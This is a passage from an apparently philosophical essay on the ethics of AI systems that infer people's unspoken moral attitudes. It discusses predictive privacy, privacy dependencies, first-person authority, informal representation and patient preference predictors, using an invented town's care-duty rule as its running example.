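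Other researchers treat the omission as a serious limitation. *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Han and Wang) argues that accurate reasoning from other people's records could disclose someone's private information, and that differential privacy simply assumes this is not a violation. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (Bell, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of population-level knowledge against individuals as a potentially serious threat that differential privacy cannot prevent.

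### Predictive privacy

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff has proposed a separate concept for this threat and, in *Predictive privacy* (2023), distinguishes it from two older concepts. The third column applies the distinction to Ana.

| Threat | Prominent since | What it would mean for Ana | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 1960s | Someone steals her messages | Data security |
| Re-identification | 1990s | Someone works out which unnamed record is hers | Differential privacy and similar techniques |
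| Prediction | 2010s | Someone applies a model built from other people's data to her | Predictive privacy, which Mühlhoff wants the law to recognise |

Under Mühlhoff's first definition, someone violates the predictive privacy of a person or group by predicting personal information about them, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction need not be correct. He describes it as a bet on a single case, based on knowledge about a population, and holds that greater accuracy would not make it legitimate to treat people differently because of such bets. The baker whom the classifier wrongly flagged would therefore have the same complaint as Ana.

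Anonymity does little to prevent such predictions, because a model can learn from records without names which messages go with which opinions. In Mühlhoff's example, even a small percentage of Facebook users stating their sexual orientation would provide millions of training examples. The company could then estimate the orientation of everyone else, including people who had deliberately left it out. Each person who consents to the use of their data is therefore also deciding for others, and Mühlhoff concludes that individual consent cannot solve the problem.

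His second definition therefore treats predictive privacy as protection of the whole community against the predictive power of large data processors. He wants that protection to begin before anyone uses the power against a particular person. On this view, the council would have reason to worry about the classifier even if the developers had used it only to calculate the 30%, because they could keep it and run it next year on a newcomer who had never heard of the project.

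The first definition fits the town less well. It could cover an adviser that noticed Chen's exhaustion without his knowledge and gave him gentler answers than it gave others, though he would probably appreciate that. It might miss Ana's complaint, since she minds somebody working out her opinion even if they treat her like everyone else. Mühlhoff does have a good reason to treat companies differently from perceptive friends, because a company can apply a finished model to millions of people at almost no extra cost.

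### Whether the volunteers wrong their neighbours

Munch and Mainz argue that the volunteers have not violated Ana's right to privacy, even if each volunteer's data help to expose her. They discuss privacy dependencies, where what one person shares allows others to infer something about another. They begin with Peter, who posts online that he has a genetic predisposition to heart disease. This reveals that his identical twin, Carl, has it too, and Carl is furious.

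Munch and Mainz leave open who is right about the twins, but argue that even if Peter wrongs Carl, people who share other kinds of information would rarely wrong anyone in this way. They rely on the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's principle that a right is justified only if the facts that determine people's duties are in principle accessible to them. Suppose a man tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly. He avoids mentioning anything medical, but the friend has read many medical papers and works out what is wrong with the brother. A duty not to reveal things in this way would make the man a wrongdoer because of what his friend knew. Genetic information is different because it is common knowledge that one twin's results reveal the other's.

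Their second argument is about fairness. If people had to answer for everything others could infer about their neighbours from the facts they disclosed about themselves, it would be odd to let them keep their own rights against such inferences. But taking those rights away would be unfair too, since people cannot foresee what will be inferred. Munch and Mainz therefore recommend holding that sharing facts about oneself neither violates other people's privacy nor waives whatever right one has against inferences from those facts.

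This helps the volunteers much more than the developers. Munch and Mainz allow that those who exploit privacy dependencies may have a duty to stop, and that people may collectively owe one another regulation. They do not argue that companies are permitted to draw such inferences. The point about waivers also conflicts with Mainz's earlier argument that a person who waives her right over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from that information. If Munch and Mainz are right, the developers cannot say that Ana gave up her objection by writing to the adviser.

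Munch and Mainz thus disagree with Mühlhoff mainly about the volunteers. Their defence of the volunteers is weaker if the developers announce that they want the data to detect dissent, because volunteers then know what the data will make possible. Munch and Mainz accept that knowingly helping a company invade people's privacy may be wrong, though they would not call it a privacy violation. They also accept that database owners have a duty to guard against re-identification, because the owners can find out about the risk. Developers who test how accurately their classifier detects dissenters know even more about what it can reveal.

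### What people can learn from the adviser's behaviour

Suppose the council avoids all this and gets its 30% from a differentially private survey. The adviser now tells the woman who asks about her mother that many families make other arrangements, which residents have never heard anyone say. If they know the council based the adviser on local opinion, they can conclude that some of their neighbours privately reject the rule.

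The noise hides each answer but not the overall level of dissent, which the council wanted the adviser to reflect. Knowing that level can also make it easier to infer Ana's view. Suppose a neighbour believes that only 1% of residents reject the rule, and he sees Ana hesitate over the customary words. If dissenters hesitate four times as often as other people, he should think it 4% likely that she is a dissenter. Once he learns that 30% of residents reject the rule, the same hesitation makes it 63% likely. The town's apparent unanimity had hidden how common dissent was, and the survey total would reveal this to him even if Ana had refused to take part.

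This leaves Ana worse off, but it is hard to call that a violation of her right to privacy, since any honest opinion poll has the same effect on people who keep quiet. The privacy objection is stronger when the adviser reflects the opinions of a very small group. If it gave softer advice only to people on a street with five households, residents could narrow the dissent down to a few families.

The adviser's behaviour would be ambiguous if residents did not know what the council had based it on. Softer advice could also come from the developers' opinions or from text written far away. Telling these explanations apart takes repeated observation, and a recent study shows how much repeated observation can reveal about a single user.

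In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that act for a user and remember the user's preferences. Such agents often keep a condensed profile instead of the original conversations. Developers commonly consider this safer because nobody can extract wording that the agent no longer has. The researchers tested whether an outsider who deals with the agent, such as a service provider, could reconstruct the profile without access to any records. Their method uses only ordinary requests and looks for preferences that would explain the agent's choices across different tasks. For example, if an agent keeps choosing vegetarian food when nobody has specified a diet, its user is probably a vegetarian.

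The researchers tested the method on four sets of tasks and three memory systems in almost 49,000 evaluations. The method's conclusions matched the hidden profiles with an F1 score of 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven existing methods. They also tested it on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented user histories and only information that each service had demonstrably kept. Its average score on these services was 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. With only 20 cases per service, the advantage was clear on Amazon's and Mem0's services but uncertain on Google's.

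Li and colleagues then tried three defences, two of which checked each answer before the agent gave it. After 16 further requests, the method still recovered about 65% as much against one of these and 90% as much against the other as it did with no defence, because answers that each seemed harmless were revealing when combined. The third defence compared each choice with what the agent would have chosen without the profile, and withheld choices once they had revealed too much. It reduced the average score to 0.187 but also made the agent less useful. No setting they tried both stopped the leak and kept the agent's full performance.

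The study covered personal preferences and facts, and did not test whether outsiders could recover moral attitudes. It applies to the town only by analogy, because an adviser based on a noisy total has no profile of Ana to leak. It would apply more directly if the council gave Chen a personal agent with access to his opinion of the rule. A care home negotiating with the agent might then infer that opinion from the agent's choices, even if Chen had never told his customers.

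The trade-off that limited the defences also applies in the town. If residents could not distinguish the adviser from one built on the professed rule, it would reveal nothing about private dissent, but it would also give the woman the same advice as before. If private opinion changed the advice noticeably, residents could infer the dissent from the change.

### Being asked

Protecting people's anonymity is different from having their permission, and the difference is easiest to see when the anonymity is as good as in the coin survey. Suppose the developers install a classifier on every resident's phone. It reads the resident's messages and estimates whether they reject the rule, with the same 80% accuracy as in the earlier example. As in the coin survey, the phone sends the estimate half the time and a random answer otherwise. It then deletes the estimate, which nobody sees.

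The classifier would flag 380 of the 1,000 residents, and about 44% of the phones would report yes. Subtracting 0.25 from that share and dividing by 0.5 recovers the 38% flagged, and correcting for the classifier's known errors gives 30%. Each report has the same privacy guarantee (ε = ln 3) as an answer in the coin survey. But the phone inferred Ana's opinion from messages she wrote for another purpose, whereas the survey asked her for it.

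Theories of privacy differ on whether this matters. On an access account, Ana has lost no privacy. Munch's account gives a less clear answer, because the developers' inquiry concerns the town, not her. The Inference Principle implies that the developers needed no further permission if they had obtained the messages legitimately.

The phone answers much of the privacy objection. Ana has far less to fear from it than from a company that keeps a file of estimates and promises to publish only the total. The remaining objection is Chen's complaint about his friend at the town meeting, that whether to add Chen's voice was for Chen to decide.

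The developers could ask for permission before running the classifier, but data from the people who agreed would improve a model that works on everyone else. If the developers used the model only on people who had agreed, they would be much closer to the coin survey. Their estimate would then describe the residents willing to take part, who may differ from the rest of the town.

The coin survey also lets people withhold their opinion unnoticed. Ana can ignore the coins and say no, just as she could leave her paper blank in a secret ballot, and nobody could distinguish her no from one the coins produced. If enough dissenters did this, the estimate would be too low, as it was when a third of them distrusted the method. The phone avoids that error only because it sends a report about Ana whether or not she wants to give an opinion.

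## What a person adds to an attitude by avowing it

The classifier on Ana's phone could infer her opinion correctly and submit it even though she never offered it. Whether she loses anything besides privacy depends on what people do when they state an opinion themselves. If they only tell others what they think, an accurate inference could do that for them. Several philosophers argue that they also do something nobody else could do in their place.

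### Reporting an attitude and taking it on

Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes theoretical from deliberative questions about one's own mind. Someone who wonders what she feels about an old friend may be asking a theoretical question, which she answers by discovering a state she is already in. If she wonders what she thinks of her chances of arriving on time, she is usually asking a deliberative question, and she answers it by considering the traffic and making up her mind.

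For Moran, a person avows a belief when they answer whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. He calls this the Transparency Condition. If someone asked Ana whether she believes that children must house their parents, she would think about parents, children and what good care takes, rather than search her old messages for clues. A system inferring her belief would have to search them. It might reach the same answer, but this wouldn't commit anyone to the answer's being true, as Ana commits herself when she answers.

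People can avow an attitude in Moran's sense without saying it aloud. Ana has made up her mind about the rule, though she has not told her neighbours or agreed to answer to them for her view.

Moran illustrates the difference with a patient in psychoanalysis. Her analyst uses evidence to convince her that she has a certain attitude, such as a belief that someone close to her betrayed her. But when she considers whether that person did betray her, she finds no good reason to think so, and therefore she can't avow the belief even though she can report it.

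The philosopher Jane Heal, discussing Moran's book, imagines a person who can diagnose her own mental states extremely reliably, as a psychoanalyst might, but without conscious thought. Even if she were always right, she could still speak about herself as she might about somebody else, because she need not endorse anything she reports.

It normally sounds absurd to say "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't", which philosophers call Moore's paradox. Moran's explanation is that a speaker who avows a belief both attributes it to herself and endorses it as true. Someone who relies on evidence about herself can attribute a belief to herself without endorsing it. Parrott, in *Expressing First-Person Authority*, gives the example of someone who notices that she walks down the road nervously and keeps looking over her shoulder. She can conclude that she believes her neighbourhood is unsafe while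 judging that it is perfectly safe, and she can say so without paradox.

### Why others take people's word about their own minds

People usually accept what even a stranger says about her own beliefs. Parrott points out that her authority differs from that of a mechanic, whom people believe about a car because he has the best evidence. A mechanic becomes more believable when he cites that evidence. But suppose a man says he believes a colleague is out to get him, and explains that his therapist has diagnosed him as paranoid and that he has caught himself watching his colleagues. Listeners would become less inclined to take his word for what he believes.

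Expertise can also be shared, and two mechanics who know a car equally well have an equal claim to be believed about it. Parrott borrows an example from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, in which a telepath can read a woman's beliefs as accurately as she can report them. Ayer thought the woman would still be the final authority on what she believes.

Parrott concludes that listeners defer to a different kind of authority, which he compares to a baseball umpire's. The umpire's call makes a pitch a strike, even if a computer can track the pitch more accurately. Similarly, only the woman can form or give up one of her beliefs by judging the reasons for it. A system might judge those reasons better than she does, but she wouldn't believe its conclusion until she accepted it herself. Parrott does not think his comparisons refute the view that people simply know their own minds best. The umpire comparison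 is also imperfect, because the umpire's call settles the matter, whereas a person can say she believes something and then fail to think or act as if she did.

McGeer's *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* allows for such failures. People need to rely on what others say about themselves, so they hold one another to what they say. Someone who says she believes in equal treatment has to act accordingly or retract, apologise or explain. McGeer argues that people owe one another deference on these matters to the extent that they treat one another as responsible agents. She quotes Moran's remark that the main idea may be that, for any person, "it is his business what he thinks", rather than that he knows best what he thinks.

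### The objection applied to the four residents

These accounts support an autonomy objection to the adviser. Even if the developers correctly infer which attitudes residents have, treating those attitudes as the residents' moral judgements assumes that residents endorse them, which a correct description of their psychology does not show.

The objection is strongest in Ben's case. If a system told him that he sometimes feels old people's wishes count for less, he would say he already knew. Like the patient, he accepts that he has the feeling but rejects what it implies. An adviser that counted the feeling as his opinion would attribute to him a moral view he has considered and rejected.

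Moran and McGeer disagree about people who have to manage their attitudes as Ben does. In Moran's view, a person who is reasoning well believes or wants what she concludes she should, without any further step. If she has to bring the attitude about by training or with the help of friends, she is inflicting it on herself. McGeer finds this too demanding. A novice pilot may know that she should trust her instruments over her sense of balance and still need a warning buzzer to make her do it.

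McGeer's main example is the clergyman Farebrother in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. He loves Mary Garth, whom his young friend Fred hopes to marry. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances with Mary. Instead he warns Fred, and tells him about the temptation so that Fred will help him keep to his decision. McGeer considers this a form of moral excellence. On her account, Ben exercises authority over his own mind when he tries to correct for his prejudice, even if he never gets rid of the feeling.

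It doesn't follow that nobody should know about the feeling. Ben might ask an assistant to warn him when he brushes aside what an old person wants, much as Farebrother relied on Fred. His objection would be to having the feeling counted as his view, not to anyone knowing about it.

Dina's case is less clear because she has never considered what her behaviour suggests. She avows that sons and daughters share the duty equally. If she saw a record of her advice, she might be appalled, or explain that the sons she advised all lived far away, or decide that she does think daughters make better carers. An adviser that copied the pattern would be treating it as her conviction before she had a chance to accept or reject it.

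Chen has considered the rule and rejected it, so he has made the commitment that Ben's feeling lacks. The objection therefore gives him little basis for complaint. The case for taking people's word also doesn't support taking his public statements at face value. Parrott assumes that the speaker is sincere and says that someone who lies loses the entitlement to deference, and Chen hides his real view when he tells a customer that he believes in the duty.

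Ana can't complain that the system credits her with a view she doesn't stand behind, because she privately does stand behind it. Her complaint must be about control over what she answers for in public. On McGeer's account, someone who tells others what she believes invites them to expect certain conduct and to ask for an explanation if they don't see it. If Ana announced her view, a neighbour who had given up her job to nurse her father might ask whether she had been a fool. Ana may have a kind and truthful answer and still not want that conversation. Exposing her view would force the conversation on her. An anonymous adviser would not, so she could object only that her opinion has affected public life without her choosing it.

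Developers could narrow the objection by also inferring whether people endorse the attitudes they have. A system that did this well would leave out Ben's feeling and keep Ana's conviction. Ben could no longer say that it had his morals wrong, but it would still be predicting people's commitments without having heard them from those people, and Ana's complaint about who decides would remain.

### Having the say and living by one's values

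The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own. Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) separates two values that people call autonomy. A person has autonomy as sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has autonomy as non-alienation if her own values or deep commitments settle it, whoever makes the decision.

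The two usually go together. But a government may impose a policy that fits a citizen's principles without getting her consent, which infringes her sovereignty and does not alienate her. Someone who stops a weak-willed friend from breaking a resolution may likewise bring the friend's life closer to her values while overriding her choice. The adviser can produce every combination:

| | Fits the person's deep values | Conflicts with them |
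|---|---|---|
| The person decides | Ana answers the coin survey truthfully | Ben, as a tired rater, picks the answer that disregards an old woman's wishes |
| Developers decide | They infer Ana's dissent and count it | They infer Ben's prejudice and count it |

The developers can tell Ana that the adviser now fits her values better than one that repeats the professed rule. This is a fair answer to a complaint about alienation, but not to her complaint about sovereignty. In Enoch's view, consent matters partly because it gives people power over what others may do to them, and nobody can use that power for Ana by working out that she would approve. Doctors face a related difficulty when they act on a prediction of what an unconscious patient would choose.

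But Ana's sovereignty doesn't extend to everything the adviser says, because it serves the whole town. At most, she can claim the right to decide whether her own opinion counts towards its advice, and the strength of that claim depends on how the developers use the estimate. The council may count the cars on her street without her permission before deciding where to put a crossing. Similarly, the council could use the share of dissenters to work out how many residents will want information about care homes. But the developers want to use it to decide how much weight the duty deserves. That treats each dissenter's opinion as a vote, and people normally decide for themselves whether to vote.

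### Being spoken for

Ana may also object that the developers are speaking for her when she never asked them to. *Informal Political Representation* (Salkin, 2018) begins with the possibility that someone is now speaking in the reader's voice, making agreements for them or conceding a point they would not.

In her later book *Speaking for Others*, Salkin (2024) defines an informal political representative as a person or group whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on matters suited to broad public discussion, although no formal procedure selected them. Because the audience confers the role, a woman who goes to a council meeting to complain on her own account may become her neighbours' representative if the councillors take her to be speaking for the street.

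Booker T. Washington was treated as a representative of Black Americans although nobody had elected him. Georgia's governor introduced him as one in Atlanta in 1895, where he told an audience of Black and white Southerners that the wisest Black Americans considered agitation for social equality to be folly. Two presidents later sought his advice on race. W. E. B. Du Bois complained that white people were only too willing to treat Washington's requests as everything Black Americans wanted.

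Salkin sorts such complaints into types in *Democracy within, justice without* (2022). The table applies five of these types to the town's adviser and to an assistant that negotiates with a care home on Chen's behalf.

| Complaint about the representative | Chen's assistant | The town's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | He asked it to find a place, not to state his moral views | The 300 asked nobody to voice their dissent |
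| Unaccountable | He can correct it or stop using it | Dissenters can't object openly without revealing themselves |
| Inaccurate | It may misread his opinion | It may misjudge how many people dissent |
| Homogenising (treats a group as being of one mind) | Does not arise | It may blend Ana's view with that of people who reject all duties to parents |
| Overcommitting | It may tie him to a position he then has to defend | It may lead outsiders to think the town has given up its rule |

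Suppose Chen's personal AI assistant writes to the manager of a care home that Chen doesn't think children have to house their parents. The manager would reasonably take this to be Chen's position, and he would have to defend it or disown it. Salkin's account of informal representation fits this case only partly, because Chen chose the assistant and a private negotiation is not a public debate. But he gave the assistant authority to arrange care, and inferring his opinion correctly does not give it authority to announce that opinion. If it used the inference only to decide which homes to show him, it would not be speaking for him.

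A general model is different because each person contributes very little to it. If Ana accepted the rule instead of rejecting it, the share of dissenters would fall from 30% to 29.9%, and the adviser's answers would hardly change. Nobody could trace any part of them to her. It is therefore hard for her to claim that the adviser speaks for her in particular.

The adviser might still speak for the dissenters as a group. On Salkin's account, that depends on how the audience treats it. If the council announces that the adviser expresses what residents privately think, and people believe this, the adviser will have the standing of a spokesman nobody chose. It won't have that standing if the woman who asks about her mother treats it as another source of advice. Salkin writes about human representatives and organisations, so any duties of the role would presumably fall on the council and the developers.

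The residents whose messages the developers rely on could also become representatives without volunteering. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, observes that people often acquire this role without knowing it or despite their protests. If 20 talkative residents had written half the messages in the data, the adviser could present their opinions as the town's.

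Salkin does not conclude that unauthorised representation is always wrong. Informal representatives can voice interests that elected ones neglect, and can show the members of a scattered group that they have something in common. No councillor will take up the 300 dissenters' view, so Chen might be glad of an adviser that voiced it without his authorisation.

Salkin asks people who represent oppressed or marginalised groups to consult those they speak for, keep them informed and welcome their criticism. The council would find these duties hard to carry out, whether or not the dissenters are such a group, because it cannot call a meeting for people who keep their dissent secret. It could use the coin survey to ask all residents whether they want their private opinions to shape the adviser. If most dissenters said yes, the council would have a reasonable answer to the group's complaint, but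 Ana would still not have agreed.

### How the values people express vary between relationships

Ana also chooses whom to avow her view to. She might tell a sister what she would never tell a neighbour. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied how much the values people express depend on whom they are writing to. Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat histories, each with one person or group. A language model rated every conversation for ten values from Schwartz's theory, including tradition, achievement and benevolence, leaving a value unrated where it found no evidence. The researchers averaged the ratings into a separate profile for each relationship, giving more weight to the more revealing conversations.

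The profiles differed enough to help identify the relationship. The researchers compared conversations they had set aside with each profile, and the closest profile was the right one 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. Before seeing any results, participants also answered questions about whether they showed more of a certain value in one relationship than in another. Excluding neutral answers, their answers matched the direction of the difference the system had found 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The questions covered the largest differences found for each participant, so agreement on smaller ones may well be lower.

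One participant's messages showed more concern with power and less with benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. He attributed the difference to what each role required. Another said he valued achievement much more than his chats suggested. A third thought he and a close friend got on better when they were less benevolent, because teasing was a sign of closeness between them.

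Koo and colleagues do not treat any of a person's profiles as more authentic than the others, or the questionnaire as more authentic than the chats. They warn against automatically treating what people express as a noisy sign of an underlying trait. Developers would do this if they averaged everything Ana writes and treated the differences as random error around her real attitude to duty. But when she repeats the customary words to a neighbour, she may be expressing something else she values, such as getting on with the people around her.

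The warning is consistent with some of what people say being more their own than the rest. Chen professes the rule to his customers but rejects it when he talks to his friend, and only the rejection is sincere. The study also measured broad priorities, which can vary between relationships without inconsistency, whereas a person either accepts a particular rule or doesn't. Its participants were mostly students and other young adults, with a median age of 19.5, and they chose which chats to share. During pilot sessions, several people admitted holding back the most sensitive ones.

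### When people are wrong about themselves

The case for deferring to avowal has to allow for how often people misreport their own values. Parrott concedes that, according to much psychological research, close friends and relatives often know a person's attitudes as well as the person does. One participant in the *Value Faces* study found that some of his profiles contradicted his earlier answers, but after rereading his conversations he decided he couldn't dispute the profiles. Some people who had chatted with Day also revised their descriptions of themselves.

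Participants also had good reason to reject some of the system's readings. It had given one man a low score for universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature) because it took literally a joke he made to his mother. It had interpreted another man's work on a task as concern for his group, when he only wanted to finish it.

McGeer describes a more troubling kind of error in Bulstrode, the banker in *Middlemarch*, who sincerely believes that he is God's instrument. He profits from stolen goods, lies, and lets a servant mismanage a sick enemy's care, and he finds a divine purpose in all of it. His conduct follows easily from his reasoning, as Moran's ideal requires, but a need to feel important has corrupted the reasoning. Anyone who deferred to his account of himself would help him deceive himself.

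An avowal can also be sincere and accurate and still carry less weight than it seems to. Enoch argues that preferences are less autonomous when injustice helped cause them. A woman who grew up with no prospect except caring for her parents may wholeheartedly endorse the duty to do so. If the lack of other prospects was unjust, her endorsement would be weak evidence that the duty is fair, and an adviser that relied on it would pass the same expectation on to her daughters.

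These are good reasons not to treat avowals as reliable descriptions of how people live, or as proof that what they endorse is right. But Parrott's and McGeer's accounts don't depend on avowals being either. A person's authority extends to what he is committed to, and others may still point out that he isn't living up to it. Suppose a man says that he and his sister should share the care of their father equally, but leaves all of it to her. An adviser that took his statement as proof that he was doing his part would support his self-deception, and one that inferred from his behaviour that he really believes sisters should do the work would excuse him. Treating his statement as a commitment serves his sister better, because she can then hold him to it.

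McGeer's account also leaves room for others to challenge what someone says about herself. A system could show Dina the pattern in her advice and let her explain it, change it or admit that it reflects what she thinks. A fluent explanation might persuade her too easily, but she would still take part in deciding what she stands for. If developers found the same pattern and built it into the adviser as her true opinion, she would have no part in that decision.

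Showing Bulstrode the evidence would achieve less, because he would explain it away. McGeer, following Eliot, thinks the best protection against such reasoning is the habit of seeing oneself as one sees others, which develops through sympathy with them. Meanwhile, the people he harms can object to what he does without first establishing what he believes.

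## The debate over acting on patients' predicted wishes

Doctors often have to act on wishes that a patient never stated. When someone is unconscious or has advanced dementia, other people must decide about treatment, and some medical ethicists want software to predict what the patient would have chosen. Their proposal has led to a well-developed debate about whether acting on a person's inferred values can respect their autonomy.

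### Substituted judgement and two kinds of predictor

Suppose Ana's mother has a severe stroke and can no longer swallow or communicate. Doctors can feed her through a tube, and they ask Ana whether her mother would want that. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital, like Ana's mother, lack the capacity to make a key decision when doctors need one. Most people have not written an advance directive, a document setting out which treatments they would accept. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* adds that existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

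In many countries Ana has to follow the standard of substituted judgement, which means making the decision her mother would make if she could, rather than the one Ana prefers or thinks best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a counterfactual question, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, and a normative claim, that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. Better predictions help only with the counterfactual question.

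Relatives often wrongly predict which treatment a patient would want. Researchers test this by asking a healthy person which treatment they would want for an imaginary illness and comparing the answer with a relative's prediction. *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024) reports that fewer than 70% of surrogates (the people who decide on a patient's behalf) predict accurately in such studies. Many also find the task distressing. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites a study in which a third of surrogates in intensive care, and nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions, developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress disorder.

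In 2014 the bioethicists Rid and Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about the treatments they would want and look for correlations between their answers and characteristics such as age and gender. If most people like Ana's mother said they would refuse a feeding tube, the program would predict that she would refuse it too.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a version called the P4 in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would further train a language model on text the patient had written, such as emails and blog posts. Doctors would then ask the model which treatment she would choose.

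### How accurate the predictions are

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to build the first patient preference predictor based on machine learning. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, describe it as similar to a P4, although it learned from a survey rather than from people's own writing. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not yet finished their own prototype.

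Language models have done about as well. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 a sample of people's choices between treatments and had it predict other choices. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with 5 sample questions to 64% with 10, then levelled off.

Earp and colleagues put more weight on a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who simulated 1,052 people using interviews of about two hours each. The researchers gave the simulations a general survey of social attitudes and compared the results with the real people's answers.

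| Who or what predicted | Basis for the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human surrogates | Knowing the patient | Fewer than 70% predict accurately |
| Starke and colleagues' program | Survey data | Up to 70.6% accuracy |
| GPT-4, in two of Cheng's experiments | Sample of treatment choices | 70.5% and 69.9% accuracy |
| Park and colleagues' simulations | Long interview | About 85% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers |

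The results come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which method is best. The last one is a score relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when they took the survey again two weeks later. If they repeated 80% of their answers, a simulation with a score of 85% would have matched 68% of their answers (0.85 × 0.80). Earp and colleagues suggest, correctly, that about 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but Park and colleagues' result doesn't show that a system can reach it.

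An accuracy of 70% is also not necessarily impressive. If seven in ten patients wanted a certain treatment, a program that predicted this for everyone would be right 70% of the time without using any information about individual patients. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably do better. But researchers can only score predictions about people who are able to answer. If Ana's mother dies without regaining capacity, nobody will find out whether the prediction about her was right.

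### Whether statistics about other people are the wrong evidence

Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor argued that it would fail to respect patients even if it were accurate. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares using it to sentencing an offender partly by how often people of the same race reoffend. Sharadin argues that a judge should consider only what bears on the particular offender, and that doctors should likewise consider only what would lead the particular patient to want or refuse resuscitation.

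In 2022 Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reviewed criticisms of this kind and concluded that they give no reason to reject the predictor. In their favor, evidence of what someone would choose doesn't have to be among her reasons for choosing it. Ana might remember that her mother wept after visiting a friend who was on a feeding tube. Her mother would not cite her own weeping as a reason to refuse one, but it helps Ana judge what her mother would want. The comparison with sentencing is also weaker than it looks, because a patient usually has an interest in doctors finding out what she would want, by whatever evidence works, while an offender has no interest in helping a judge predict his crimes.

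Statistics about similar people serve unusual patients badly. If Ana's mother disagrees with most women of her age, the predictor will tend to predict that she wants the treatment they want. The P4 is meant to solve this by learning from her own words. Starke and Jox doubt that it would, because a fine-tuned model might still express the most common views in its original training data, only in the patient's favourite phrases. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how developers fine-tune the model, and that only tests can settle it.

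Starke and Jox also think that respecting a patient means understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, which requires someone who knows her. Earp and colleagues answer with the example of a grandfather who would not want treatment in a coma if his chance of full recovery were below 25%. A family that knows this can act on it even if they never understood why.

### Whether fulfilling a wish respects a choice

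Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that giving someone the right treatment is not the same as respecting their autonomy, an objection that would apply even to a perfect predictor. Huang and Cong, in *Ethical consideration of the limitation of substitute judgement and AI preference predictors*, describe his example of a doctor who deceives a patient into taking a placebo. The patient wants the placebo's effects, as the doctor may reasonably assume, but the doctor has still not respected her autonomy, because he decided for her. Annoni argues that if matching a patient's values were enough when she is unconscious, it would also have to be enough when she is awake, and the deception would be acceptable.

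Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reject that step. They say that respect for autonomy takes different forms depending on what the patient can do. A competent patient's current choice has clear priority, and a doctor who deceives her undermines it. When she can no longer choose, doctors should look first to any advance directive and then to the values she held while competent. Earp and colleagues add that Annoni's standard would rule out practices that most bioethicists accept, such as emergency treatment of unconscious patients and broad consent to future research on stored tissue.

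Annoni did not accept the reply. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) quotes his requirement that preferences be "directly expressed by the patient through some specific act of self-determination". An advance directive meets this requirement, but an inclination that a model infers from old emails does not. He thinks that honouring a patient's identity and easing the burden on relatives could still justify the P4, but that respect for autonomy could not.

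Much of the disagreement is about which kind of autonomy is at stake. A survey of German doctors, *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity, much as Enoch separates having the last word from living by one's own values. A correct prediction can keep treatment in line with the values of Ana's mother, but it can't give her the last word. Ana can't do that either, however well she knows her mother, so Annoni's objection applies to relatives as much as to software. He accepts this and wants doctors to rethink how they justify substituted judgement in general.

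Earp and colleagues have the better case about patients who can't choose. Acting on these patients' values seems to respect them more than ignoring those values would. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) asks whether accurate predictors could also lead doctors to overrule the considered preferences of competent patients. Earp and colleagues' defence would not permit that, however accurate the prediction, because it depends on the rule that a competent person's own choice comes first.

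### Whether the system is feasible or desirable

Sharadin objects on technical grounds that a system trained to predict text may not be good at predicting anything else. Models of the atmosphere also make predictions, he points out, but no amount of data would enable them to predict medical preferences. He adds that a language model's answer can change with features of the question that should not matter, such as its politeness or punctuation. Two doctors who asked about the same patient in different words might get opposite answers.

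Earp and colleagues concede that this sensitivity to wording is a problem, but note that wording sways people too. They expect testing to decide the matter. The results so far count against the comparison with the atmosphere, since language models can predict treatment choices to some extent. Hospitals could also reduce the effect of wording by asking the model the same question in many ways and discarding the prediction if the answers disagree.

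Sharadin's moral objection is that predictors might change what people want. A system rewarded for accurate predictions does equally well whether it learns people's preferences or makes those preferences easier to predict. He thinks video recommendation systems may already change preferences in this way, and that it would be far more serious if the choice were about life support.

The objection has little force once a patient is unconscious, because a prediction can't change her preferences. This concern matters more if people consult the system while they are well. Someone who asks it every year what she would want may gradually come to want what it predicts.

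### Evidence that already answers the question

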